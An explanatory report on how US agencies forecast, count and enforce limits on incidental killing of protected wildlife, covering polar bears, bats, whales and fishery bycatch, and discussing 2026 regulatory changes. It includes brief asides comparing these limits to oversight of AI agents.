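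This is the reverse of PBR, where better data produce a larger number. A high forecast is the cautious choice when the Service is deciding whether the eagle population can bear the deaths, or how much the company must do to compensate for them. But if the same forecast becomes the limit, a company with worse data gets a looser limit. The company at Bitter Ridge instead based the limit on the average. With that method, even an honest forecast will turn out too low about half the time.

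### Forecasting harm to polar bears

In October 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service issued a five-year rule that lets oil and gas companies working along the Beaufort Sea coast of northern Alaska apply for permission to incidentally take small numbers of polar bears and walruses. Most of the effort went into forecasting the effect on bears, which the industry and the Service did in very different ways. The Service's March proposal for the rule, *Marine Mammals; Incidental Take of Polar Bears and Pacific Walruses* (2026), describes both methods.

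The Alaska Oil and Gas Association, which requested the rule, relied mainly on crews' reports, which recorded an average of 16 disturbances a year between 2014 and 2024. Because bears have been spending more time on the coast, the association instead used the average for the five years with the most disturbances, which was 24. It also expected about nine dens near industrial sites over the rule's five years. From a review of past cases, it estimated that 87 percent of dens would be unaffected, 11 percent would be disturbed and 2 percent would involve possible injury.

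The Service used a predictive model. For bears out in the open, the Service estimated how many bears the crews would meet in each place and season, then multiplied that number by the share of meetings that disturb the bear. It is 99 percent confident that this share is at most 12 percent when the water is open and at most 20 percent when there is ice. It made similar calculations for aircraft and boats.

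Dens needed a separate simulation because a mother who leaves her den too early can lose her cubs. The Service ran it 10,000 times, placing an average of 6.5 dens a year on land within a mile of planned work and estimating whether the work would disturb the bears inside. The two methods gave these forecasts for the five years:

| | Oil and gas association | Fish and Wildlife Service, March |
|---|---|---|
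| Disturbances | 123 | 422 |
| Possible injuries | Fewer than 1 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one death | No deaths expected | 45% |

The gap exists partly because the Service tries to count any act that might disturb a bear, since that is also harassment, and allows for bears that nobody saw. The association believes that crews notice nearly every bear near their work, while the Service points out that darkness, snow and fog can hide bears. The Service accepts that its model is more likely to overestimate take than to underestimate it.

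In 2025, the one recent year available for checking the forecasts, two companies alone reported 43 disturbances in the area. That is nearly twice the association's forecast of 24 and above the highest year in its ten-year record, which was 35, but less than half of the 91 a year that the Service's model predicts. One year is too little data to show which method is better, but it suggests that averaging past reports, even from the worst years, can give too low an estimate when the animals' behavior is changing.

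Walruses rarely enter the Beaufort Sea, so neither side needed an elaborate model for them. Most recent sightings were of one or two animals, although a barge met a group of eight in 2025. The Service allowed for 20 disturbances a year in a population of about 257,000.

### From forecast to findings

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service then had to decide whether these numbers were small and whether their impact was negligible. Its older regulation merges the two ideas, but the Service now treats them as separate tests, as courts have done.

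The first test depends on how many bears the 91 disturbances involve. In earlier rules, the Service assumed that every disturbance involved a different bear. This time it estimated how often crews see the same bear again, and concluded that the 91 disturbances would involve only 43 bears. Under the old assumption, the yearly share would have been 10 percent of the stock, which the Service estimates at 907 bears. Alaska News' *North Slope oil rule now covers accidental polar bear deaths* (2026) reports slightly different figures for the final rule, in which the Service expects companies to take up to 49 bears in the worst year, or 5.4 percent of the stock. A draft assessment lowers the stock estimate to 819 bears, which would raise the share to 6 percent. The Service found that the number was small, and the choice between 907 and 819 seems unlikely to change that.

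In the final rule, the Service puts the chance of at least one death at 12 percent in the riskiest year and 43 percent over five years, but says it expects no deaths. In the proposal, it said this was because the probability was low and the median number of deaths in its simulations was zero.

The median is a weak reason because it is zero whenever the chance of a death is below 50 percent, even at 49 percent. The average number of deaths over the five years must be at least 0.43, and it is probably higher because mothers often have two cubs. Opponents of the rule objected that a chance above 40 percent is substantial, and they seem to be right about that.

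The probability is also uncertain. To estimate how bears react to disturbance early in the denning period, the Service used 13 case studies, one of which may have involved a mother abandoning her den. One case in 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 36 percent. The association says nobody has documented an incidental polar bear death from oil and gas work in the area. The Service agrees that it has no definitive evidence of one, but adds that cubs could have died without anyone seeing the whole sequence of events.

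The Service has a better argument that the population could withstand a few deaths. About 120 females in the stock make dens each year, roughly half of them on land. The Service estimates that an average of 50.7 of the litters on land would have at least one cub alive in spring without any disturbance, and 50.5 with it. A mother who loses her cubs can also breed again the next season. So even if the chance of a death is much higher than modeled, the disturbance would probably have little effect on the stock's growth.

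This reasoning is limited because it considers one industry's activities at a time. Several activities could each have an effect too small to measure but together have a serious one. PBR is meant to detect this by counting deaths from every human cause, but the Service does not compare the forecast with a PBR in any of the seven numbered reasons for its proposed finding of negligible impact. It does say that it considered hunting, other human-caused deaths and climate change, and concluded that they did not change the result.

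The Service chose not to turn its forecast into a cap. The previous rule authorized no lethal take, according to the Federal Register. The new one covers any incidental take, including a death, as long as the company was following the rule's conditions, Alaska News reports. For example, companies working on land in winter must search for dens from the air with infrared cameras, and in denning season they must stay a mile away from any known or suspected den.

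The Service says that limits based on its estimates are hard to enforce where darkness and snow can hide the harm, and that companies that follow the rules should not be liable for a wrong forecast. Opponents replied that the law does not allow the agency to cover deaths it doesn't expect. An oil company on the North Slope, unlike the Columbia survey, has no limit that triggers shutdowns once reached, so the protection depends on whether the conditions work and companies follow them.

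## How is take counted when much of it goes unseen?

Searchers found two dead Indiana bats at Bitter Ridge in the fall of 2024, but the company's consultants estimated that the turbines were killing 11 a year. The permit limits deaths whether or not anyone finds the bodies, so someone has to estimate the total from the few that are found.

### Why counts come out too low

At a wind farm, some carcasses land outside the search area, scavengers carry off others before the next search, and searchers miss some of the rest. The limited search area alone can leave most deaths uncounted. At the Foote Creek Rim wind farm in 2001 and 2002, crews searched within 63 meters of half the turbines. *Calculations of overall probability of detection g at Foote Creek Rim* assumes that 80 percent of the carcasses at a turbine fell within that distance, so the searched ground would have held only 40 percent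 of the total.

Many carcasses at sea sink or drift away. Bettridge lists estimates of the share that people find: 46 percent for Hawaiian monk seals, 36 percent for North Atlantic right whales, less than 10 percent for common dolphins, and close to zero for many open-ocean species. One common dolphin found dead on a beach may therefore represent more than ten deaths.

Some animals also die long after they are injured. A whale that dies slowly, tangled in fishing rope, is probably less likely to float ashore than a healthy one killed by a ship. Entanglement accounts for 87 percent of the serious injuries documented in right whales, but only 49 percent of the deaths among whales that experts examined. The gap suggests that carcasses are a misleading guide to the causes of death as well as the total, though it may also exist because ships kill more whales outright.

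When observers cover only some fishing trips, scientists have to estimate the total number of deaths from the ones observers see. If observers watch a tenth of the trips and see 30 dolphins die, scientists can multiply by ten and get a reasonable estimate. This works badly for rare events. Suppose a fleet kills one whale a year and observers watch 5 percent of its fishing for five years. There is a 77 percent chance that they see none of the five deaths, and the estimate is then zero. If they see one, the estimate is 20 deaths, or four a year, so no possible estimate matches the true rate of one a year.

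For a stock that can bear only one death a year, Bettridge recommends watching 80 percent of the fishing to get a roughly unbiased estimate from one year of data, or 20 percent if scientists pool five years of data. By contrast, *Linking by‐caught cetacean traits to fishing techniques* cites advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea to monitor at least 5 percent of each fleet's effort. Monitoring 5 percent may be enough for animals that fleets catch often, but not for the rarest ones.

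### Observers, cameras and search crews

Fishery observers are trained people who sail with the crew and record what comes up in the nets. The US government pays for many of them, while some fleets, including the larger vessels fishing for groundfish off Alaska, pay for their own. Coverage often falls short. *Patterns of Dolphin Bycatch in a North-Western Australian Trawl Fishery* found that observers covered about 16 percent of the fishing between 2003 and 2009, and only 8 percent by the end, although the rules required 22 percent. Where skippers decide which trips take an observer, those trips may also be unrepresentative of the rest.

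Cameras can record every fishing trip, but people still have to watch the footage. 1News' *Fears for NZ dolphins as commercial fishing vessels going unmonitored* (2024) reported that New Zealand had put cameras on 122 vessels, about half its commercial fleet, as part of a $68 million program. Nine analysts reviewed the footage and passed some of it to three others for a further check.

Survey ships carry protected species observers, like those on the Columbia ship. The survey operator must supply and pay for them. The observers watch the surface, but whales spend much of their time below it, and the noise can disturb animals several kilometers away. If observers saw one in five of the whales that the noise reached, the survey could disturb five times its limit before their count hit that limit.

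A wind company with a section 10 permit pays for its own monitoring. The agencies' *HCP Handbook* interprets the law as requiring that monitoring to provide enough information to assess compliance. The company has a conflict of interest, because it hires the people whose findings could restrict its turbines. Requiring an outside firm helps somewhat, but the firm may still want to please the company so that its contract is renewed.

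### Do people report the harm they cause?

The cheapest method is to ask fishers to record what they catch, and many countries require them to. Researchers can use cameras to check how complete these reports are.

Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, studied two Australian fisheries that installed cameras in July 2015. Fishers already had to log every contact with a protected animal, and that duty did not change. The researchers compared logbooks from the first two years with cameras to those from the previous six, using only vessels that had fished in all eight years. The rates that fishers reported rose sharply:

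| Fishery | Animal | Before cameras | With cameras | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longline (per 1,000 hooks) | Turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 | 6 times |
| Longline (per 1,000 hooks) | Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 | 9 times |
| Gillnet (per 1,000 meters of net) | Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 11 times |
| Gillnet (per 1,000 meters of net) | Seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 12 times |

These multiples are rough because the early rates are so low, with a seabird rate before cameras of about one bird per 1.7 million hooks. Emery and colleagues also could not rule out that more animals had moved into the fishing grounds. But reports of fish that the crews kept did not rise significantly, while longline crews reported throwing back about twice as many fish as before. It is also unlikely that turtles, seabirds, dolphins and seals all became several times more common in the year the cameras arrived.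 Some crews may have fished more carefully on camera, in which case the earlier underreporting was worse than the table indicates.

Elsewhere the gap is smaller. In the Australian trawl fishery, observers recorded dolphin deaths at more than twice the rate that skippers recorded in their logbooks. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, found that reported seabird captures on New Zealand snapper boats rose from 0.0044 to 0.0089 per 1,000 hooks once the boats had cameras. After adjusting for season, vessel and other factors, they estimated a 1.6-fold increase within the trial fleet, or a 2.2-fold increase when they included the rest of the snapper fleet for comparison. The boats had volunteered for the trial, so their skippers may already have been more careful about reporting.

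The later national program produced larger increases. By April 2024, according to Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024), fishers with cameras were reporting 3.5 times as many albatross interactions and 6.8 times as many dolphin captures as before. A year later the figure for dolphins was 6.1, according to an official quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. The industry group Seafood New Zealand replied, in the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin catch increase could be ‘random’*, that "random fluctuations" might be part of the explanation. Dolphin captures are rare, so chance may have contributed, but it becomes a less convincing explanation when the increase lasts.

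Some underreporting is unintentional. Finnish law requires fishers on Lake Saimaa to report any seals they catch, yet *Effects of fishing restrictions* found that observed deaths of the lake's endangered ringed seals were about a third of the estimated total. Small seals can slip out of a net unseen as the crew hauls it in.

The evidence doesn't support multiplying every logbook by the same number, because underreporting varies with the fishery and the animal. A related government study, *Evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues), found that underreporting also varies a lot between boats. For US marine mammals, Bettridge's guidelines treat totals from logbooks alone as minimum estimates.

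Cameras seem to improve reporting even when analysts check little of the footage. In the Australian fisheries the target was 10 percent of hauls from each vessel. Fisheries New Zealand's *Protected species capture interactions* (2023) found reasonable agreement between reported and estimated captures even on trips whose footage nobody had assessed. If fishers can't predict which hauls an analyst will check, they have a reason to report all of them honestly. (An AI agent's activity log is more like a camera than a logbook, provided that the agent can't edit it.)

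### From carcasses to deaths

To estimate deaths from a carcass count, a wind company needs to know the detection probability, g, which is the chance that searchers find a given animal that dies at the site. The company can measure most of this with trials. Staff put out carcasses in known places and check how many the searchers find. They also revisit carcasses every few days to see how long they last before scavengers take them.

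Suppose 40 percent of the dead bats land in the searched area, 70 percent of those last until the next search, and searchers find 60 percent of those that remain. Then g is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.17. Real calculations are more detailed. *Wildlife Mortality Estimator for Low Fatality Rates and Imperfect Detection* (Dalthorp, 2023) describes software that allows for carcasses that searchers miss once and find later, and for deaths outside the search season.

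*A Framework for Decision Points to Trigger Adaptive Management Actions* (Dalthorp and Huso, 2015) gives typical values of g, the probability that a carcass is found. Intensive searches for bats in the Midwest may reach a g of about 0.3, while searches limited to the roads and gravel pads around turbines may have a g of 0.1 or less. For eagles, whose carcasses are large and last longer, 0.8 may be possible. Companies can raise g by searching more often, clearing vegetation or using trained dogs.

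The simplest estimate of deaths is the number of carcasses found divided by g, the probability of finding any given carcass. If searchers find two carcasses and g is 0.2, the estimate is ten deaths. But if they find none, the estimate is zero, however badly they searched. Dalthorp and Huso give the example of 150 deaths with a g of 0.01, where searchers have a 22 percent chance of missing every carcass.

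The US Geological Survey's "Evidence of Absence" method was built for this problem. It treats each death as an independent event with the same chance of detection. If M animals died, the number found, X, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(X found | M died) = [M! ÷ (X!(M − X)!)] × g^X × (1 − g)^(M − X)

When searchers find no carcasses, X is 0 and this reduces to (1 − g)^M, the chance of missing every carcass. The method then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each value of M is, given what searchers found. That requires a prior, a set of weights assigned to the possible values of M before anyone searches.

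The easiest prior to work with is a flat one, which gives every number of deaths the same weight. With no carcasses found, the probability that at most m animals died is then:

P(M ≤ m | none found) = 1 − (1 − g)^(m + 1)

With g = 0.3, this comes to 94.2 percent for m = 7 and 96.0 percent for m = 8, so the upper bound at about 95 percent is 8 deaths. With g = 0.8, it is 80 percent for m = 0 and 96 percent for m = 1, so the bound is 1 death.

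A flat prior is a little strange here, because it treats a thousand deaths of a rare bat as no less likely beforehand than one. The first version of the software used it anyway. Dalthorp and Huso switched to a "reference prior" for their simulations and planned to build it into version 2.0. It gives each value of M a weight of √(M + 1) − √M, which shrinks as M grows. Dalthorp's 2023 package uses this prior by default and offers the flat one as an option. The choice usually makes little difference, but it matters when searchers find few carcasses or none:

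| Detection probability, none found | 95% upper bound, flat prior | 95% upper bound, software's default prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

At the lowest detection probability, the choice of prior changes the answer by ten animals. A better search reduces both the upper bound and the influence of the prior.

The estimate depends on g. If the trials put g at 0.3 but its true value is 0.15, the actual number of deaths is about twice the estimate. The software can allow for uncertainty in g, but not for misleading trials, such as those where the planted carcasses were easier to spot than real ones.

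### Testing compliance

To test compliance, officials compare the permit's limit with an estimate of all the deaths so far. That estimate can be the median, which is about as likely to be too low as too high, or a more cautious upper bound, which the true total probably doesn't exceed. Company and government representatives negotiate which to use and write the choice into the permit.

Dalthorp and Huso simulated a wind farm with a limit of 60 deaths over 30 years. The probability of detecting a carcass (g) was 0.3 for the first three years and 0.08 after that. In this run, the true total passed 60 in year 25, and the median estimate passed it in year 26. The 80 percent upper bound passed 60 in year 14, when only 39 animals had died, and the 90 percent bound passed it in year 10, when 30 had died.

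The median is clearly more accurate, but it is designed to detect that a wind farm has exceeded its limit, not to prevent it. A wind farm that kills animals at exactly the permitted average rate still has a nearly even chance of ending up over the limit. In the simulations, using the 80 percent bound cut that chance to about 10 percent. But in many of the scenarios, it also made wind farms that were keeping to the permitted rate lose about eight years of normal operation, on average.

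Dalthorp and Huso suggest that the median may be acceptable when the limit comes from a forecast and exceeding it would not immediately endanger the species. Errors at different wind farms also tend to cancel out. Using the median seems reasonable for a widespread bat, but less so for a species with one small population near one project, where nothing would cancel out the error.

The cautious bound also gives a company more reason to search well than the median does. If searchers find no carcasses and g rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the 95 percent bound under the default prior falls from 18 deaths to 5, while the median falls only from 2 to 0.

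US agencies can't justify caution just by saying that the species deserves the benefit of the doubt. In a 2023 case about right whales and lobster fishing, a federal appeals court ruled that the National Marine Fisheries Service was wrong to think the law required worst-case assumptions. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Regulations for Interagency Cooperation* (2024) explains that the court wanted agencies to address uncertainty "through accepted scientific techniques". The case was about forecasting harm, not checking compliance, but an upper bound with a stated probability looks more like an accepted technique than a bare worst case does.

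Permits can also include an early warning, like the one at Bitter Ridge. Dalthorp and Huso's version uses the death rate over three years and goes off only when the data would be very unlikely at the permitted rate. In one example, a wind farm is permitted to kill an average of two animals a year, and g is 0.3. Five carcasses in three years suggest almost 17 deaths, nearly three times the permitted 6, but the warning doesn't go off until a sixth is found. This avoids punishing a company for bad luck, but it lets a real problem continue for a while.

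Companies don't always search every year. USGS's *Some Approaches to Accounting for Incidental Carcass Discoveries in Non-Monitored Years* considers a plan with one year of formal searches at a g of 0.15, followed by four years in which maintenance crews might find a carcass by chance. A find shows that at least one animal died, but nobody has measured how likely the crews were to notice a carcass, so it's hard to tell how many others died.

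### When nobody can count the animals

Some animals are too small or well hidden to count even with good trials. For example, nobody can realistically find every young fish that dies when a construction project muddies a stream. In such cases, an incidental take statement may limit a surrogate, something easier to measure that stands in for the number of animals, such as the area of habitat disturbed or the amount of sediment in the water.

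US courts sometimes allow agencies to use a surrogate to measure take. In *Arizona Cattle Growers' Association v. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted habitat conditions as a surrogate if the agency links them to the take of the species. But it rejected an incidental take statement for cattle grazing that depended on whether ecological conditions improved, because this standard was too vague to show when take had exceeded the allowed level.

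In *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen* (2007), the same court rejected a statement that covered all the spotted owls affected by a planned timber harvest. Loggers who followed the plan could never exceed a limit defined by the plan. The Fish and Wildlife Service also hadn't explained why it couldn't give a number of owls.

The two wildlife services put similar conditions into a rule in 2015. An agency that uses a surrogate must describe the causal link between the surrogate and the take, explain why counting individual animals is impractical, and set a clear standard for when the project has exceeded its limit.

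These conditions make a surrogate enforceable, but they don't make it accurate. A builder who clears the permitted 50 acres has complied even if twice as many animals lived there as the agency expected. A cap on how many records an AI agent may delete would have the same weakness, because how well it limits wrongful deletions depends on how accurately someone has estimated the share of deletions that are wrongful.

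## What happens when a take limit is exceeded, and have limits worked?

If estimated Indiana bat deaths at Bitter Ridge exceed 69, the permit will no longer protect the company from liability for further deaths. The Fish and Wildlife Service could then suspend or revoke the permit, but the turbines would not stop automatically. Elsewhere, reaching a limit can close an entire fishery within days, restart a review, or merely bar the holder from using a simpler permit next time.

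### Closing a fishery

Hawaii's shallow-set longline fishery has had one of the strictest limits. Its boats catch swordfish on long lines of baited hooks near the surface, and the hooks also catch loggerhead and leatherback turtles. The fishery shut down in 2001 after conservation groups sued. The National Marine Fisheries Service reopened it in 2004 but required rounded hooks that turtles are less likely to swallow, fish bait instead of squid, and an observer on every trip. The agency also capped the fleet at 17 loggerheads and 16 leatherbacks a year, counting turtles released alive. Reaching either number closed the fishery until January.

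| Year | Reason for closing | Closing date |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 17 loggerheads | March 20 |
| 2011 | 16 leatherbacks | November 18 |
| 2018 | Settlement of a lawsuit over a higher loggerhead limit | May 8 |
| 2019 | 17 loggerheads | March 19 |

The closures were quick because observers saw nearly every turtle, so nobody had to estimate a total or argue about which estimate to use. Few other permits are monitored this well.

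Under a shared cap, though, a careful crew can lose most of its season because of turtles that other boats caught, and every crew has a reason to fish early in the year, before the fleet reaches the cap. In 2020 the agency added per-trip limits. A boat that catches five loggerheads or two leatherbacks must now stop fishing and return to port.

The agency also removed the fleet-wide cap on loggerheads that year but kept the one on leatherbacks. The number of loggerheads nesting in Japan, where these turtles come from, had been growing. A fixed cap becomes harder to stay under as a species recovers, because the same amount of fishing catches more animals.

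Fewer turtles were hooked under the 2004 rules. *Reducing sea turtle interactions in the Hawaii-based longline swordfish fishery* (Gilman, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2007) found that catch rates fell by 90 percent for loggerheads and 83 percent for leatherbacks. The hooks and bait, which every boat had to use whether or not the fleet was near its cap, probably caused most of the drop. But the cap guaranteed that the total would stay low even if the new gear worked less well than expected.

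Closing the fishery may have harmed turtles elsewhere. Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues (2009), in *Unintended consequences*, estimated that the shutdown from 2001 to 2004 led to 2,882 additional turtle interactions, because American buyers switched to swordfish from foreign fleets that hooked more turtles. The exact number is unreliable, since it depends on sparse data from those fleets and on how much more they fished because Hawaii's boats had stopped. But the same problem can arise with any limit that covers only some of the suppliers in a market.

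### Reopening a review

When a federally approved project exceeds the amount of take allowed in its incidental take statement, the agency responsible for the project must restart consultation immediately. The statement does not protect the excess take from liability, but the project can often continue during the consultation.

A new consultation can also end with a higher limit. The Hawaii fishery's 2019 review produced a statement allowing 36 loggerheads a year, about twice the old cap. Raising the limit can be right if the population has grown or the first forecast was poor. It would be worrying if agencies did it routinely, because the limit would then just follow the harm the project was already doing.

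Even the duty to restart consultation has been disputed. In 2024 the wildlife services removed their own obligation to request it, leaving that to the agency running the project. A federal court in California struck down the change on March 30, 2026. The court found that the services had not adequately explained why they were abandoning decades of practice, according to the law firm Holland & Hart's *Recent Protected-Wildlife Developments* (2026). The government appealed on May 29, as Bloomberg Law's *Interior Appeals Ruling Vacating Endangered Species Regulations* (2026) reported.

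### Negotiating a plan

For marine mammals that die in fishing gear, the main consequence of exceeding the limit is a negotiation. When human-caused deaths exceed a stock's potential biological removal (PBR), the National Marine Fisheries Service is supposed to assemble a take reduction team of fishers, conservationists, scientists and officials. The team has six months to draft a plan, which should bring deaths in fishing gear below PBR within six months of taking effect. The longer-term goal is to bring them close to zero within five years.

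The agency has often missed these deadlines or not started at all. In a 2008 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 16 of the 30 stocks that met the legal conditions for a team had one. False killer whales near Hawaii had qualified since 2004, but agency officials told the auditors that they lacked the money for a team.

Teams can work, as the harbor porpoises of the Gulf of Maine show. Gillnets in the northeastern United States killed more than 1,000 porpoises in most years of the early 1990s. A plan that took effect in 1999 closed some areas for part of the year and required crews in others to attach pingers, which make a noise that porpoises avoid. The estimate for 1999 was 270 deaths, well below PBR. (Separate closures to protect cod probably helped.)

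Deaths then rose again, partly because many crews were not using the pingers properly. In 2010 the agency added an automatic penalty: it would close a large coastal area each fall if the porpoise death rate stayed above a target. It did, and the first closure was due in October 2012. The agency moved it to February 2013 at the fishing industry's request, and dropped the policy in October 2013.

North Atlantic right whales have done worse. They have had a team since 1996, but for most of that time estimated deaths have exceeded their PBR, which is less than one whale a year. About 380 remain, according to *URGENT! Senate “Permit Reform” Bill Guts Protections for Whales*, an October 2026 appeal by the International Marine Mammal Project, a campaign group.

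In 2022 Congress paused new right whale rules for the lobster fishery until the end of 2028. *Jared Golden's bill to extend pause on lobster rules clears House* (Shepherd, 2026) reported in September that the House had voted to extend the pause. The extension would last until 2035, and in October it was waiting for a Senate vote. Right whale deaths still exceed PBR, but Congress can decide that this requires no further action.

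### Losing a permit, or never having one

The general eagle permits for wind farms have a milder penalty. If a company finds four eagles of one species that its turbines killed or injured during the five-year permit, it can keep operating until the permit ends but can't get another general permit. It must instead apply for a specific permit, which involves an individual review.

This rule counts the eagles that people find and doesn't correct for the ones they miss, so a company that searches badly is more likely to keep its access. The penalty has also become harsher than its designers presumably intended, because specific permits for wind farms are now difficult to get. Holland & Hart explains that a July 2025 memo sent these applications to the Interior Secretary's office for review, creating a near freeze. In April 2026 a court blocked the memo, but only for members of the organizations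 that had sued.

Companies without a permit risk prosecution. In April 2022, ESI Energy, a subsidiary of the wind company NextEra Energy Resources, pleaded guilty to three counts of violating the Migratory Bird Treaty Act after golden eagles died at its wind farms in Wyoming and New Mexico. It acknowledged that at least 150 bald and golden eagles had died at 50 of its 154 wind farms since 2012. A court ordered it to pay about $1.9 million in fines and $6.2 million in restitution, and put it on probation for five years. During that time, it had to spend up to $27 million on reducing eagle deaths and apply for permits.

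Prosecutors said ESI had gained an advantage over competitors that spent money on siting their turbines carefully and getting permits. If regulators don't act against such a company, those that comply are left at a disadvantage.

The government might not bring the same case today. In April 2025 the Interior Department's lawyers restored an earlier opinion that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act does not prohibit accidentally killing birds. A second law also protects eagles, but its maximum civil penalty is $16,590 per violation, according to Holland & Hart. The maximum under the Endangered Species Act is $65,653 for a knowing take and $1,659 for an unknowing one. A large wind company could easily treat the smaller sums as a cost of doing business.

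Private citizens can also enforce the Endangered Species Act by asking a court to stop a violation, although they can't collect penalties. In 2009 the Animal Welfare Institute and others sued the company building Beech Ridge, a wind farm in West Virginia. Nobody had found a dead Indiana bat there, but the judge concluded that the turbines were virtually certain to kill some. He allowed the company to run them only during the bats' winter hibernation until it had an incidental take permit, which it received in 2013.

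### Have limits worked?

The largest study of federal consultations measured effects on projects, which are easier to measure than effects on animals. *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examined all 88,290 section 7 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. Most were informal and took a median of 13 days. The other 6,829 were formal consultations, the kind that can produce an incidental take statement, and took a median of 62 days. In only two consultations, the Service found that the project was likely to jeopardize a species, and no project had to stop or change extensively because of such a finding.

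Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. Their results are good evidence against the complaint that consultation blocks development, but they don't settle whether it protects animals. Developers may have fixed the worst problems before or during consultation, in which case the lack of rejections is a success. The Service may also have been too lenient. Distinguishing between these explanations would take data on how projects changed during consultation, because a count of final decisions looks the same in both cases.

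Supporters of the Act often point to its low extinction rate. In *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, Bittel (2026) reports 32 extinctions among about 1,700 listed species. That impressive rate reflects everything the Act does, including habitat protection, captive breeding and bans on hunting. Some of the species would have survived without the Act.

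Langpap and Kerkvliet (2012), in *Endangered species conservation on private land*, come closer to testing permits. They compared species covered by habitat conservation plans, which every section 10 permit requires, with similar species that had no plan. The covered species were more likely to be improving and less likely to be declining. However, they measured success using the Fish and Wildlife Service's own status reports. A plan also includes land purchases and changes in operations as well as a limit, so the benefit might come entirely from the land purchases.

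No study appears to isolate the effect of the limits themselves, and the Hawaii turtles show why that would be hard. Loggerheads and leatherbacks both had strict caps in the same fishery. Martin, Siders and colleagues (2020), a team of mostly federal scientists, estimated that the loggerhead population was growing by about 2 percent a year while the leatherback population was shrinking by about 6 percent, though both estimates were very uncertain. The fishery was catching so few turtles that it had little influence on either trend. Leatherbacks also die in other countries' nets, and people take their eggs from beaches. A limit can therefore fully control one activity while the species continues to decline.

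The evidence that limits and the measures attached to them can reduce harm from a particular activity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help a species recover. They seem to work best when someone can count the harm reliably and the consequence of exceeding a limit doesn't depend on a new decision.

### How small authorizations add up

A hypothetical population of 10,000 animals grows by 2 percent a year. An agency receives 40 applications, each for a project that will kill 0.1 percent of the animals annually. Any one project would reduce the growth rate only to 1.9 percent, a change no survey could detect, so the agency could reasonably call each project's effect negligible. But if it approves all 40, they will kill 4 percent a year, and the population will shrink by 2 percent a year and lose a third of its animals in 20 years.

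Section 7 has a safeguard against this. Each consultation is supposed to add the new project's effects to an environmental baseline, which includes the effects of earlier projects. If the agency keeps the baseline up to date, the thirtieth applicant should face a tougher review than the first. But to do that, the agency needs running totals of the harm it has authorized and the harm that has occurred.

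The Fish and Wildlife Service did not have such a total for most species when GAO examined consultations in western states in 2009. It had databases for a few, including the northern spotted owl, but for the rest, biologists had to rely on their own files and memories. GAO checked 64 consultations that required monitoring reports, and in 40 (63 percent) the field office could not account for all the reports. A complete list of authorizations would still not have shown how much harm the projects had actually done.

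These findings are 17 years old, and the Service has since moved more of its records online. Any remaining gap would still be serious at the scale that Malcom and Li describe, with almost a thousand formal consultations a year. (Hundreds of companies with small harm budgets for their AI agents could create the same problem if nobody added up the charges.)

The California court's March ruling dealt with a similar problem for habitat. Under a 2019 rule, agencies judged damage to a species' critical habitat by its effect on the habitat "as a whole". According to Holland & Hart, the court held that this allowed piecemeal destruction, because a small project rarely makes much difference to a large area. The court also struck down a provision that let agencies count promised countermeasures without evidence of binding plans to carry them out.

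### The 2026 changes

On March 31, the day after that ruling, the Endangered Species Committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico from section 7. This committee of senior officials, often called the "God Squad", can allow a project to go ahead even if it may wipe out a species. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program records that the vote was unanimous and relied on a previously unused provision. Under that provision, the committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Secretary Pete Hegseth's stated reason was that lawsuits over Gulf drilling were hindering the country's energy supply.

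The exemption quickly affected other disputes. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that Gulf oil and gas activities were likely to jeopardize Rice's whale, of which roughly 50 remain, unless operators took further precautions. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in June that the exemption made a challenge to that analysis moot.

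Several groups have sued over the exemption itself, and the cases filed in appeals courts are now all before the Fifth Circuit. The Center for Biological Diversity also sued in a lower court in Washington, the same one that had refused to stop the committee from meeting. The Justice Department argued that only appeals courts can review the committee's decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026).

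On July 14 the two wildlife services published their rule rescinding the definition of "harm", effective September 14. The old definition had covered significant damage to habitat if it killed or injured animals. *Agencies Rescind “Harm” Definition*, in Endangered Species Law and Policy, describes the definition as the main way the Act had affected private activities. The Federal Register notice leaves existing permits and incidental take statements in place, since reopening them would be disruptive and, in the agencies' view, bring only speculative benefits.

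A week later the Fish and Wildlife Service ended a policy that had automatically extended the take ban to newly listed threatened species. It must write a separate rule for each species listed as threatened from August 20 onward.

The Service's director, Brian Nesvik, went much further in a memo to staff on September 14. Under his interpretation, a person takes an animal only through an affirmative act that is intentionally directed at a particular animal and affects it directly and immediately. Cutting down a tree full of roosting bats does not qualify unless the purpose is to kill or capture the bats. Nesvik gave a second example, which Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) quotes: "A vessel that inadvertently strikes a whale has not taken it". (The National Marine Fisheries Service, not Nesvik's agency, is responsible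 for whales.)

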